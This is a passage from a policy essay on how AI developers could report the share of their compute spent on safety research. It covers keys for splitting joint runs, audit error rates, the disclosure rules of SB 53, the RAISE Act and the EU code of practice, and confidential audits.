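A reader of such a report couldn't recalculate the safety share under a different key. Lab A's version would show 47.5% of all compute for serving customers, 2.5% for safeguard classifiers, 46.5% for capabilities R&D and 3.5% for non-capabilities R&D (leaving aside any customer traffic that it later trains on). Dividing 3.5 by the 50% that goes to R&D gives the familiar 7.0%, but the 46.5% includes the 26 units of joint runs without showing them separately. If Lab A split that line into 33.5% for capability-only runs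 and 13% for joint runs, a reader could work out the whole range from 7% to 33%. Dean and Larsen didn't need the extra line for a cap on capabilities research, but adding it would take little extra work, since the company has to inspect each workload for capability effects anyway.

Another gap is that Dean and Larsen's example chart has no separate line for evaluations. They count evaluations as internal inference, meaning running models for the company's own use, and divide that category by whether the work has significant effects on capabilities. Evaluations make up 3 of Lab A's 7 safety-only units, so readers would want to see them listed separately.

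The 30 descriptions would be a good check on the safety figure. Because the draw is in proportion to compute, each pick has a 10% chance of landing on a misclassified project if such projects use 10% of the non-capabilities compute. The chance that at least one of 30 picks lands on one is

**1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%**

If only 2% of the compute is in the wrong category, the chance falls to 45%. The reader also has to recognize the mistake from a short description, so the real chance is lower.

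The estimated error rate matters more for a safety share than for a cap. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is tolerable beside the 64% that capabilities R&D takes up in their example, but it is larger than the entire 4% for non-capabilities R&D. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had kept to its cap without being able to tell whether its safety research had doubled.

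According to Park's summary, Anthropic's narrower suggestions are to publish category definitions and rerun the classifier on a random subsample. The subsample would include work that the company did not label as safety, so it could reveal errors that Dean and Larsen's project descriptions can't. Classification errors can matter a lot. If the true share is 6%, a classifier that mislabels 1% of the other compute as safety adds 0.94 percentage points to the reported share, while one that misses a tenth of the real safety work subtracts only 0.6.

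But rerunning the same classifier would reproduce any systematic mistake. For a different metric, the proportion of research that AI leads, Park lists validation of the judging model by a third party or by another company's model. That would be a sensible addition for compute too. Anthropic treats the metrics as prototypes and, according to IT之家, sees the lack of a uniform method and of independent verification as obstacles to comparing labs.

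Neither proposal, as Dean and Larsen and Park describe them, includes a result under a second key or a restatement when the key changes. Both would be easy to add, and the lack of a restatement could matter soon because a prototype metric is likely to change.

### What the law requires

No current law or code in California, New York or the European Union requires developers to publish a breakdown of compute by purpose.

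California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Large developers of these models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to disclose in it how they divide their chips between safety and capability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a compute threshold and requires published safety frameworks.

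The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes somewhat closer. Its documentation form has an entry for a model's training compute, which regulators can request. At Lab A, that entry would mostly cover the 20 units in the final run and reveal little about the other 80. The code's safety chapter also commits signatories to giving the people who manage serious risks adequate resources, including computing power. The code sets no percentage and no method for calculating one, so a company can make its own case that its resources are adequate, which the regulator can then question.

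Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure they propose in a company's SB 53 framework, and later move it to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation, because they want a channel that punishes misreporting. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer carries out its framework, so a figure there would carry more legal risk than the same figure in a blog post. But the law would do little about favorable allocation, because a developer that states its key openly hasn't made a false statement merely by choosing a generous one.

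New legislation could give outsiders the access to check the figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that frontier AI laws include auditing and embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has begun working with such evaluators. Anthropic wants them to monitor metrics including its compute allocation. They could then check the records behind its 6%.

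### Is a bare percentage really uninterpretable?

If a developer announces that safety takes up 12% of its compute and gives no further details, the figure is still partly interpretable. If it is honest, the compute it counts is at most 12% of the company's total, because dividing the same amount by a narrower denominator would give a larger percentage.

A reader who also knows that the denominator is R&D compute, and that the numerator includes every safety-only run, can say more. The key may add some joint compute to the safety-only compute but can't subtract any. If *s* is the safety-only share of R&D compute and *j* is the joint share, then

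**s ≤ reported share ≤ s + j**

The safety-only runs use at most 12% of R&D compute. Because the reported figure is an upper bound, a low one is more informative than a high one. A developer that reports 2% on these terms can't have a large separate safety program, whatever its key. A developer that reports 30% might have a large program or only a large training run.

How precisely a reader can estimate a lab's safety-only compute from its reported share depends on the size of its joint runs. Lab B reports 13.5% under an equal split, and its joint runs use 9% of R&D compute. A reader who knew those two percentages but not the split could place its safety-only compute between 4.5% and 13.5% (it is actually 9%). Lab A reports 20.0% and its joint runs use 26%, so the range is 0% to 20% and the lower limit is uninformative.

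Public spending totals give a rough dollar value for the percentage. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If R&D took between a third and two-thirds of that, 6% of R&D compute would cost roughly $200 million to $400 million a quarter. This assumes that the measured week in July was typical and that safety researchers' chips cost as much per unit of compute as everyone else's. Even so, the percentage clearly represents spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

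People sometimes suggest that an undisclosed key is harmless as long as it stays the same, because the trend would still be right. Let *k* be the fraction of joint compute that counts as safety. Then the reported share is *s* + *kj*, and if *k* doesn't change,

**Change in reported share = change in s + k × change in j**

The trend is accurate if joint runs keep the same share of R&D compute. A rise from 10% to 13% then means that safety-only work grew by exactly 3 percentage points, and the reader doesn't need to know *k*. But if the joint share could have grown by as much as 5 points, the change in safety-only work could be anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 2. A bigger pretraining run can therefore raise the reported percentage even when safety-only work hasn't grown.

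*k* can change even if the developer keeps the same key. Under the proportional key, *k* rises whenever safety-only work does, so a reader who assumed a fixed *k* would overestimate a change in Lab A's safety-only work by about a third.

A developer that keeps its key secret could still make its trend interpretable by having an auditor confirm that *k* hasn't changed and by publishing how much the joint share has moved. That would disclose almost as much as the short version of the specimen, which would also let readers compare the developer with other labs.

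### Trade secrets and confidential audits

The serious objection to disclosure is that compute breakdowns are commercially sensitive. Lab A's table shows that post-training takes two-thirds as much compute as pretraining, which hints at how heavily the lab relies on reinforcement learning. If rivals also knew that Lab A spent $5 billion on R&D compute, they could estimate that its post-training cost about $400 million.

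Frequent reports would also reveal timing. In the calendar where Lab A does all its final pretraining in 10 weeks, joint runs take up 16% of R&D compute in an ordinary week and 51% in a pretraining week. Competitors who saw a report every two weeks would learn almost immediately that a new model was coming. An annual report would show 26% without revealing the timing, and Lab A could delay it by a few months as an extra precaution.

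Companies publish sensitive numbers when they see a reason to. OpenAI released the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for its models going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve, and noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. Competitors can probably learn more about a lab's progress from a loss curve than from one line for all its joint runs. But both companies chose what to release, and their publishing loss curves doesn't prove that a detailed compute table is harmless.

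The alternative to public disclosure is a confidential audit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research, suggests that companies might share some of them only with governments or third-party auditors. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. That is surely right for a regulator enforcing a cap, who can see the numbers even if the public can't.

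The evaluation organization METR worked under this kind of arrangement for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined confidential evidence at Anthropic, and the company had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

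METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. SB 53 similarly requires a developer that redacts trade secrets from its published documents to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

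A safety share would suit this arrangement better than METR's subject did in one respect, because an auditor can check GPU-hours against logs. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a safety share has the same weakness, since the auditor can't determine from logs how to divide Lab A's joint runs. If the auditor chose a key in private and published only "10.4%, verified", readers would know that the arithmetic was right but not how the joint runs had been divided, so they still couldn't interpret the percentage.

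Most of the eight items would tell a rival nothing about how to build a model. These include Lab A's definition of safety, its denominator, its unit, and its even split of dual-purpose research. Only the sizes of the individual runs are plausibly sensitive. Lab A could give those to an auditor and publish its 7% for safety-only runs, a combined 26% for joint runs, and the audited 10.4% under its own key. Readers couldn't recompute the 10.4% without the separate sizes of post-training and dual-purpose research. They could still see that it lies near the bottom of the range from 7% to 33%, and they could compare Lab A with any developer that published the same three figures.
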